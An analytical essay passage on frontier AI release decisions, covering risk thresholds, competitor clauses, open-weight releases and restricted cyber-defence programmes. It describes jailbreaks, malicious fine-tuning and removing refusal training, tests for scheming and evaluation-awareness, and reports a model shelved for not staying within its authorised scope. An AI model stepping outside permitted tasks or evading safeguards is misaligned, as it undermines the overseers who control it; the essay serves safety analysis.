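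Given the same evidence, a developer that releases models unless it finds a danger would publish Kestrel, while one that restricts them unless it can rule danger out would not. A more principled approach is to compare the two possible mistakes. If offering a dangerous model through an API is 20 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the developer should restrict Kestrel when the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. Kestrel's risk is below that limit, so the developer can offer it through an API. If publishing dangerous weights is 100 times as bad, because nobody can take them back, the limit drops to 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent. Kestrel's risk is above that, so the developer should not publish the weights. The ratios are invented, but anyone making such a decision relies on some ratio, even if they don't state it.

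Anthropic has not applied one standard. It was unsure whether Mythos 5 had reached CB-1, and treated it as though it had, out of caution. It was also unsure about CB-2, but there it relied on its best guess that the model fell short. This could be defensible if the extra precautions at CB-2 were much more burdensome than those at CB-1, but Anthropic also considers the weapons at CB-2 the hardest to defend against.

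Anthropic has also changed the wording of its policy. From October 2024, it had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Under the July 2026 version, the threshold for automated AI research is met if Anthropic "determines" that certain conditions hold. Read literally, this means that uncertainty now counts in a model's favour rather than against it. Uncertain cases are becoming common. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective.

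No finite set of tests can prove that a model lacks an ability, so a developer could cite the need to rule out danger to justify withholding almost anything, including from hospitals and small companies that need better defences. This standard is most reasonable where the harm would be very large or irreversible and where more testing could soon reduce the doubt, as it did for Astra within a month.

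### When competitors don't follow the rules

A developer with strict safeguards loses customers if a rival sells a similar model without them. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protections. News coverage, including *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), led with this clause. OpenAI also set conditions. It would announce any such change, make sure the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

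The argument for the clause is that attackers will use whichever model is easiest to misuse, so OpenAI's strict safeguards prevent little harm once a competitor offers a model with weaker ones. But the promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival still allows OpenAI to weaken its own considerably. If the rival stops 90 of every 100 harmful requests and OpenAI stops 99, OpenAI could drop to 91 and keep that promise while letting through nine times as many as before. The main protection is the clause's condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. If several developers adopt the same rule, each can cite the others' weakest safeguards as grounds for relaxing its own.

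Anthropic went further in February 2026. Until then, it had promised that, whatever other developers did, it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels" (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said that it could not commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet.

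Anthropic replaced the old pledge with commitments that depend on its competitors. These commitments mostly apply to "highly capable" models, which the July policy defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such a case, it will delay until it matches their level of safety. If it learns that one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will try to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

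These commitments don't require Anthropic to delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the situation it gave as its reason for the change. It does have to publish an analysis of its competitors and acknowledge when its own models pose significant risk in absolute terms, which at least stops it from presenting "no worse than the others" as "safe". But the old pledge would have been most valuable when it was hardest to keep. Competitors and governments that could once have counted on Anthropic to stop in that situation no longer know whether it would.

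Anthropic's best reply is that pledging to stop alone might not reduce the total risk. That depends on how close its rivals are and how much they copy it. Its chief executive seems to hold two views on how much they copy it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that good practices at one company spread to others through competition for staff, and that these effects are "very strong". The February rewrite is based on the assumption that restraint by one company may let the others take the lead. The two views are compatible if companies copy improvements that require little sacrifice and ignore those that require a lot, but in that case setting an example won't produce a pause.

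After dropping the pledge, Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause, and in July it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where the policy did not require it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026. It also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that no safety incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called "a real competitive cost". These decisions suggest that developers can pause voluntarily despite commercial pressure. But both companies chose when to pause and can choose when to resume, and six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than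 an open-ended halt.

The competitor clauses may already matter. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its AI research threshold, based on what it expected from future models, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). A day earlier, it had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold. Anthropic's obligations under its own policy now depend on whether its rivals are about to reach the same threshold and how well prepared they are, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to judge either.

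In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complained that it was also making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. It proposed shared thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before going past each threshold. A common measure would make it harder for a developer to redraw its own thresholds, but perplexity tracks general ability, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in their knowledge of viruses.

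## Why have some developers judged it safe to publish model weights?

Since August 2025, OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Meta have each published the weights of a capable model after testing it for dangerous abilities. The usual argument is that attackers can already download models about as good, so one more adds little danger. Thinking Machines makes this argument most fully. A developer can make it without claiming that its model is harmless. But the estimate of added danger depends heavily on what the developer compares its model with, and small increases can add up.

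### The argument, premise by premise

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Developers should judge a release by the harm it adds, and not by everything the model can do.
2. Attackers can already get other models and tools that help them nearly as much.
3. Tests on a version without safeguards show roughly the most that an attacker could get out of the model.
4. The model is not so cheap, easy to use or easy to adapt that it will attract many new attackers.
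5. The benefits of publishing the weights exceed the small harm that remains.

The first premise is about how to make decisions, and it is plausible because withholding one model doesn't take any other out of circulation. The next three are factual, and a developer has to establish them afresh for every model. They fit into a simple formula, which gives the harm added by each class of actor:

number of actors × (chance of success with the new model − chance with the best available substitute) × harm from each success

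Adding up the classes gives the total. Here are some invented figures for one year's use of a model with some hacking skill:

| Class of actor | Number | Chance with best substitute | Chance with new model | Harm from each success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 10,000 | 0.10% | 0.11% | $10 million | $10 million |
| Skilled criminal groups | 100 | 5% | 6% | $50 million | $50 million |
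| State hacking teams | 10 | 50% | 50% | $1 billion | None |

The release adds $60 million in expected harm. The state teams do the most damage but account for none of the increase, because they already have tools as good as the model. Now suppose there were no open-weight substitute, and that with ordinary software the beginners had a 0.01 per cent chance of success and the criminal groups 2 per cent. Releasing the same model would then add $300 million, five times as much, because the beginners and criminal groups would have had weaker tools without it.

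The formula relies on the fourth premise because it treats the number of attackers as fixed. If the model's convenience led another 2,000 beginners to try, their attempts would add $22 million, more than twice what the model adds by helping the original 10,000.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts potential attackers into four groups, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. These groups affect each other, because a skilled team can strip out a model's safeguards and share the result for ordinary users to download. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, points out that thousands of such "uncensored" versions are already available on Hugging Face. An estimate of what beginners can do with an open model should therefore assume that somebody else has removed the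 safeguards for them.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) says that developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers vague. Zhang proposes that they specify an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before running any tests. A model that is useless to someone with a free weekend might be valuable to a group with two years, so a finding of "no uplift" means little unless the developer specifies which attackers it covers.

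The argument is also of little use to the leading developer. Open models trail the best closed ones by an estimated 3 to 12 months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so when a developer finishes the world's most capable model, nobody can download a substitute. The second premise is then false, and the developer needs a different argument for publishing the weights.

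### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, almost six years after it published the full GPT-2. Two months earlier, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company had said it expected its upcoming models to reach the High threshold in biology. It also said that waiting for a biological threat event before deciding on safeguards was unacceptable.

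OpenAI could have learned little about the safety of releasing gpt-oss from ordinary safety tests, because anyone could retrain the model after downloading it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used malicious fine-tuning, which meant adapting the model for biological and cyber misuse as an attacker might. They then compared it with other open and closed models. Tse and colleagues now regard this kind of test as necessary before an open-weight release. They argue that testing an unmodified model shows only the least an attacker could do with it, and that tampering with the model gives a better idea of the most.

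Zhang reports that on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models. Two leading Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, scored about the same. The best models on the test scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Zhang says the study concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities, though judging by these scores, any addition was probably small.

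A closed model like o3 is a full substitute only for an attacker who can get past its safeguards, so that comparison is less reassuring than it looks. The Chinese models are a better comparison because attackers could download and alter them too. They support OpenAI's decision fairly well, since an attacker who wanted help with failed experiments already had two models to choose from in August 2025.

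But the same scores mean that several downloadable models had come close to expert level on a test of practical biology. That is alarming in absolute terms, yet a developer who considers only marginal risk has no reason to take it into account. However, the test measured the quality of answers, and the laboratory trial with beginners showed that people may be unable to turn good answers into successful laboratory work.

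### Thinking Machines' Inkling

In 2026, Thinking Machines published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It said they were not the most capable models at the frontier, so it concentrated on whether they would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It called matching existing models on dangerous tasks "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, its adaptability or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use.

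The Inkling models scored in line with other open-weight models on all of the company's own tests. These covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and hacking, other kinds of misuse, and harmful prompts in 17 languages that combined text, images and audio. The weapons and hacking tests measured both the models' knowledge and their ability to apply it in realistic settings.

Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules on misuse, and Handshake AI studied how the model responded to vulnerable people, such as users at risk of suicide. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected it was being tested. FAR.AI, the only one to test the abilities most relevant to national security, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in CBRN weapons and hacking. None of the four found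 abilities that would meaningfully increase the danger from existing open-weight models, and those that compared safeguards did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker.

Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the CBRN and hacking tests. The altered models did no better than existing open-weight ones. This is good evidence that refusals had not masked a dangerous ability, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do. Training a model to stop refusing is easier than training it to be better at the dangerous work, which an intelligence service could attempt using documents that no developer has.

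Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk". It also argued that models at least as strong in the relevant fields were already downloadable, and that defenders already had to cope with them. The conclusion is reasonable for a model behind the leaders. The company admitted that it had not worked out what evidence should justify each step towards open weights, or how uncertainty should affect the decision. It expects to need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

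### Meta's changing decisions on Muse

Meta's decisions are harder to explain, because within six months it kept one model closed and then opened a successor. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was Meta's first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. The public could use it through Meta's website and app, and selected users through an API. The article suggests that Meta kept the model closed because its heavy spending has to start paying for itself. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said at the time that the company had "plans to open-source future versions".

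There was also a safety reason not to publish Muse Spark's weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, because the company could not rule out that the model would contribute materially to an attack. It rated the risk after safeguards as "moderate or lower". The safeguards were trained refusals, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of suspicious users. None of these would have reliably stopped someone who had the weights from misusing the model.

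Meta rated the hacking risk "moderate or lower" mainly because the model was not very good at hacking. That kind of finding is much more likely to remain true after the weights are published, since a downloaded model is no more skilled than the same model behind an API until somebody improves it.

Meta also tested Muse Spark on some of the hardest steps towards using a chemical or biological weapon, and compared it with three open-weight models that it did not name. A higher score means more ability:

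| Steps tested | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Developers should compare models separately on each hard step, because an average can hide the one ability an attacker was missing. Muse Spark's average was only 2.4 points higher than model A's, which Meta could have cited as a reason to publish the weights in April. But Muse Spark scored 13.4 points higher on the chemical steps, and attackers could have used it for those and model A for the biological ones.

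Meta then offered outside developers API access to an updated version, Muse Spark 1.1, which can use software tools. In August, the same month as Zuckerberg's essay in favour of distributing AI broadly, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model derived from Muse Spark. TechCentral.ie reports that Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and a permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

On 15 October Meta published Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta states that it gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met the company's thresholds for release. The announcement includes no test results for dangerous abilities, but Meta refers readers to a separate model card for details and promises a full evaluation report.

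The October release was based on a later version than April's, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). Meta had judged the April model under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework and the October one under a Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The two judgements are comparable if only the framework's name changed, but if the criteria for release also changed, "met the thresholds" may not mean what it would have meant in April.

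The extra safety training alone cannot explain the change. Meta's April judgement depended on safeguards, some of which existed only on its own service, and the new safeguards are a kind that people can remove with further training. A sound case for publishing would therefore have to show that the underlying model was less dangerous than Meta had feared, or that other open models had caught up.

The second explanation is plausible. Arab 48 reports that in Meta's own comparison, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a programming test and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 85. But that test didn't measure chemistry, where the April model stood out. The most useful result would be the new model's score on the same chemical and biological steps after a tester had removed its refusals and trained it for the task.

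Muse Spark Open was also no longer Meta's best model. By October Meta had a stronger one, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie. A rule like this is easy to follow and keeps the most capable model behind safeguards, but it depends on how a model compares with Meta's other models, and building a better model doesn't make the earlier one less dangerous.

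The April result on hacking may not apply to the new model either. Irregular found that Muse Spark failed at long attacks because it did not use what it learned in one phase to plan the next. Meta advertises Muse Spark Open as excelling at "long-horizon tasks, complex software engineering, and multi-step reasoning". Improvements in those skills may well have fixed the weakness that made the April model look safe.

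The number of people who can use the model is growing too. Meta says Muse Spark Open can run on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Tse and colleagues argue that mostly well-resourced groups could misuse the largest open models, because running and retraining them takes a lot of computing power. That was a fair assumption when such models needed a data centre. Retraining Muse Spark Open would take much more computing power than running it, but one group could retrain it and share the result.

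Muse Spark Open's licence does little to stop people who mean harm. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* argued in 2024 that Meta cannot stop people from using its Llama models in ways it forbids. The article cites researchers at Indiana University who found many dark-web hacking tools that ran on jailbroken versions of Llama 2.

### Ten small increases

Suppose, as an illustration, that each new open-weight release adds 5 per cent to the risk from everything already available. The developer compares its model with the latest substitutes, finds the increase small and publishes. The next developer does the same, but with a baseline that now includes the first model. After ten releases the risk has grown by a factor of

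1.05^10 ≈ 1.63,

an increase of about 63 per cent, although nobody ever approved more than 5. Tse and colleagues warn of this effect and advise developers to review from time to time whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

A defender of the argument can reply that developers should still compare a new model with its current substitutes. When the tenth developer decides, the first nine models are already on thousands of computers, and refusing to publish another will not remove them. If the tenth release adds 5 per cent, the developer can prevent only that increase and should not be blamed for the earlier ones.

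The reply holds for a single decision but not as a general rule, because each published model becomes a substitute that other developers will cite when they release their own. Developers that publish in the same month can also each compare their model with last month's and report the same small increase. Anyone writing a policy, for one company or the whole industry, has to consider what happens when everyone follows it.

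One remedy is to compare each new model with both the latest substitutes and what was available on a fixed date. Developers might agree, for example, to stop when the risk had risen by 20 per cent since that date. In the illustration, the first three releases would bring the increase to about 16 per cent and the fourth to about 22, so the fourth developer would have to withhold its model or make it safer. That seems unfair to the fourth developer, whose model is no worse than the others, and it works only if somebody keeps the running total. Özcan and colleagues found that developers had no common standard for deciding when to publish weights.

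Tse and colleagues combine fixed and moving limits. They recommend suspending the release of any model that crosses certain red lines, defined by outcomes such as enabling a biological threat. They also argue for lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer cannot rely on filters, account checks or monitoring. But they base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models, and recommend only light measures for those well below that level. As closed models improve, a model that would need the fullest testing this year could qualify for the lightest in a few years. Its release would then be suspended only if it was found to cross a red line, which light testing might not reveal.

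### A mistake that nobody can correct

A developer that withholds a model today can still publish it next month, but it cannot withdraw the weights once they are published. Waiting therefore has a value that the formula leaves out, which depends on what the developer expects to learn. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing a model brings $10 million in benefits each month, and that three more months of testing would catch half of the models that would cause $1 billion in harm. If the model has a 2 per cent chance of being that harmful, waiting costs $30 million and saves $10 million on average, so the developer should publish. If the chance is 10 per cent, waiting saves $50 million on average and is worth the cost.

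Staged access lets a developer learn about a model while some people already benefit from it. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, took this approach with GLM-5.3. It first gave the model to vetted security partners because the model's skills could be used for attack as well as defence. It then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework by Tse and colleagues presents this as good practice. Z.AI helped write the framework, so this is not an independent endorsement, but the order of the steps is sensible.

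Even a careful test can go out of date, because people keep finding better ways to use a published model. They can connect it to a search engine, write better software to run it as an agent, or retrain it with methods that did not exist when its developer tested it. Tse and colleagues say developers should repeat the affected tests after any material change in training, tools or the form of release. If the weights are already public, developers can use a bad result only to shape the next release and warn defenders.

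Better tools increase the harm a new model adds, even if they help the old models in the same proportion. In the invented figures above, beginners had a 0.10 per cent chance of success with the best substitute and 0.11 per cent with the new model. If a new tool triples both, the chances become 0.30 and 0.33 per cent. Beginners' chance of success is still only a tenth higher with the new model, but the harm it adds through them has risen from $10 million to $30 million.

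The risk from publishing a model's weights also falls over time, because better open models eventually make the old one irrelevant. GPT-2, for example, gives attackers no advantage today. A release does most of its damage before attackers have something better, and defenders can use that time to prepare, though this is harder in biology than in software.

### Do the benefits shrink as well?

The fifth premise is that the benefits of publishing a model exceed the harm it adds. Some of those benefits improve security. Thinking Machines cites the team that won an American government contest for automated cyber defence, which fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. It also credits open weights with the discovery that refusal training is shallow. Researchers with access to the weights found that much of this training affects only the first few words of an answer, and that they could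 stop a model from refusing by removing a single pattern from its internal calculations. Attackers can use these findings too, but without them developers would be relying on refusal training without knowing how easily it can be removed.

Publishing weights also lets outsiders check a developer's claims, and lets hospitals, universities and poorer countries adapt a model without asking a foreign company for permission. Tse and colleagues add that it spreads influence over AI beyond a few companies and states. Some of these benefits are hard to quantify.

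A developer who measures a model's harm against existing models should measure its benefits the same way. If an attacker gains little from Inkling because similar models are available, so does a hospital. Thinking Machines can't fairly credit Inkling with everything people do with open models if it counts only the harm Inkling adds. The argument for publishing is strongest where a new model offers something legitimate users lacked and attackers didn't need, such as good performance in a neglected language, lower running costs for a clinic, or training choices that outsiders can inspect. A more capable model at the same price helps both legitimate users and attackers.

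One version of the fifth premise avoids this problem. A developer might say that open models are valuable as a group, that the group survives only if companies keep contributing to it, and that each release therefore deserves a share of the credit. That is reasonable, but if the releases are judged together, each developer also has to accept a share of the 63 per cent.

### Can filtering the training data remove dangerous knowledge?

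The argument that publishing weights is safe would be much stronger if developers could publish models that never had the dangerous knowledge. An attacker can undo a model's refusals because the knowledge is still in the weights. Methods for making a trained model forget this knowledge have mostly failed. Tse and colleagues report that these methods tend to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it, and that researchers defeated some of the best by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

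Filtering takes place before training, when the developer searches the data for documents about, say, producing dangerous pathogens and removes them. Thinking Machines believes this could work in biology because much of the relevant knowledge is experimental findings, such as which reagent works under which conditions, that a model learns from documents and would struggle to deduce. The company cites work by O'Brien and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues in 2025, in which filtering out CBRN-related documents lowered models' scores on tests of harmful ability and left unrelated abilities intact.

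Tse and colleagues call filtering training data one of the most durable defences, since models trained on filtered data resist malicious fine-tuning far better than models that developers try to repair afterwards. Filtering also helps with the problem of the ten small increases, because a model that is excellent at law, medicine and programming but poor at virology adds little to what attackers can do and doesn't give the next developer a more dangerous baseline to cite.

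Filtering stops a model from being the source of the removed knowledge, but an attacker can still give it the missing documents or connect it to a search engine that finds them, and a model with good general reasoning may make sense of them. Filtering should still help against beginners, who often don't know which documents they need, but much less against a trained biologist who does.

Nobody has yet established which training documents produce which abilities, or how to reliably find all the relevant ones in a collection the size of the public internet. If developers remove too little, the model can infer the rest, but removing too much makes it less useful to people who develop vaccines or treat poisoning, because they read many of the same papers. Thinking Machines accepts that dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge may overlap too much to separate cleanly, and describes the approach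 as an open research question.

The method looks least promising for hacking, which AISI thinks models increasingly learn as they get better at programming in general. A model that can't find flaws in a program is not much use to the programmers it is meant for.

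## Why have other models been withheld or given only to selected users?

Since April 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each limited access to a new model, mainly because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. They wanted defenders to use these models before attackers had anything similar. The tightest limits lasted between a few days and about two months, after which the developer sold the public a version with stronger safeguards. OpenAI also shelved one model because it did not reliably keep to the tasks it was allowed to do.

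### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it claimed that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about). The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, powered by its new frontier model* mentions two that programmers have since repaired: a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to process video. Outsiders can't easily check the total, because publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. In *Claude Project Glasswing*, Anthropic, like AISI, attributes the model's skill to its general ability to understand and modify complex software.

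Before the launch, a draft announcement leaked through a badly configured website. It warned of coming models that could exploit flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic thought the model might make large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year. The company also expected other developers, some perhaps less careful, to reach the same ability soon, and thought the consequences for national security "could be severe" (Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*). Withholding Mythos Preview would reduce the danger from that model but not from later models built elsewhere, so somebody had to find and repair the flaws before those models arrived.

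Anthropic set up Project Glasswing for this purpose. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. These partners make sense because so many people depend on their software. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a small firm that installs the update is safer without using the model itself. But a water company that runs custom software doesn't get this benefit for that software, and someone still has to examine it.

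At the time, Anthropic announced no plans to sell the model, but it published a 244-page model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and test results. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the first model card Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling.

Anthropic widened access on 2 June. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company was adding about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 original partners, which had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Some of those flaws may not have been repaired, and attackers can use a flaw until users install the repair. Adding partners also creates more opportunities for a leak. As an invented example, if each organisation had a 0.1 per cent chance per month of letting an outsider use its access, the chance of at least one leak in a month would be about 5 per cent with 50 organisations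 and 18 per cent with 200. A developer might therefore expand such a programme gradually even when it trusts every applicant.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public, with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) calls Fable 5 the first publicly available model in the Mythos class. Anthropic had limited who could use a model of this class in April, but now it let almost anyone use one, with restrictions on what they could ask for.

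Anthropic's tests had shown that Mythos 5 could probably help expert teams develop biological weapons, and the company was also worried about hacking. The public release therefore depended on the safeguards. Anthropic, the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them, but nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting a wide range of forbidden help. Anthropic expected that someone eventually would, so it also monitored use and required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, which gave it time to investigate successful attacks.

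Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received an export control order on 12 June, three days after the launch. Export controls restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, and this order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees and those living in the United States. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that the Commerce Department issued the order and that Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

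The government cited its national-security powers but did not explain its specific concern in its letter. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. This is the best available explanation for the suspension, but it comes from the company, not from a published government finding.

According to Anthropic, the suspected jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws in it. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor, known flaws. It said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find these flaws without a jailbreak. It called the incident a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

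Anthropic argued that the jailbreak added little to the existing risk. If it only gave people help they could get elsewhere, it was a poor reason to withdraw a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But a method that exposes minor flaws in one program might expose serious ones in another, and a single demonstration can't rule that out. Anthropic also had an interest in getting its product back on sale. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

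### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after suspecting that it had critical hacking ability. On 7 August 2026, the company announced this suspicion and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet new security requirements. It rated the model Critical on 1 September, based partly on tests led by experts. In those tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. Astra also combined flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

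OpenAI feared both that criminals would use these skills and that the model would use them without permission. It trained Astra to refuse more of the harmful requests it receives, and in tests with jailbreaks the model refused 91.5 per cent of them, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would still have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also needs its other protections, which include separate filters, stricter limits for accounts it considers risky, and monitoring that can stop the model during a task.

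Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, got Astra first, on 3 September, and that paying customers and developers were to follow within days. Fast Company Middle East reported that the public version would refuse advanced tasks such as discovering exploits. OpenAI initially reserved the most advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers and planned to extend it to approved defenders through Daybreak.

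In mid-November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying ChatGPT subscribers and API customers on similar terms. It charged 20 per cent less per token than for GPT-6 Astra. CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades* reports that the model blocks some high-risk hacking requests and that OpenAI planned to support approved defensive research through Daybreak. The model is rated Critical for hacking and High for biology and chemistry. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a High rating for speeding up AI development. In response, OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters.

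In August, OpenAI paused some of its work because of a possible Critical rating. By November, it was selling a model with that rating at a discount. Its framework allows such a release if the safeguards are good enough. But Critical is the framework's highest level, so a model that is even better at hacking won't trigger a higher rating, and OpenAI and its outside testers will have to notice when the safeguards are no longer enough.

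### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 but gave it only to selected users. Google claimed that the model could find, confirm and repair critical software flaws on its own. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that one such flaw was in software that hospitals use worldwide.

Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reported that Google wanted to finish testing Gemini 4 Argon with US government agencies and a few trusted partners before releasing it more widely. Google was also adding measures to monitor the model's reasoning and stop it if it went outside its assigned task. Google was probably also concerned about misuse. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) had limited an earlier cybersecurity model to governments and trusted partners because people could use it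 for attack as well as defence, and the company wanted to give defenders a head start.

The selected users got Argon through Google's Fairwind Program, without the usual restrictions. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on organisations that apply. A member may give access only to its internal security teams, must track which employees use the model, and can't share or resell it. Members can use it for work that might otherwise look like an attack, such as analysing malicious software or simulating a break-in with permission.

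Google, OpenAI and Anthropic run similar programmes, but on different scales:

| Programme | What approved users get | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations in April 2026, with about 150 more from June |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | OpenAI's main models, for common defensive work | 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces across both Daybreak tiers by September |
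| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Specialised models for more sensitive work | Included in the figure above |
| Fairwind (Google) | Argon with specialised cyber abilities | Hundreds of new partners, announced in October |

Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers on 13 October, less than two weeks after announcing it. Free users still had no access, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. That limit probably has more to do with cost than security, since a criminal could buy access for $20 a month, the price of the cheaper subscription according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*.

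Google widened the release even though, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon*, its assessment could not rule out that the model had reached several danger thresholds. He found the 217-page safety report frustrating because he often couldn't tell what its scores meant. Two weeks of testing with partners can reveal problems that a developer missed, but the case for public access still depends mostly on the safeguards.

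### A model withheld because of its own behaviour

OpenAI had also planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

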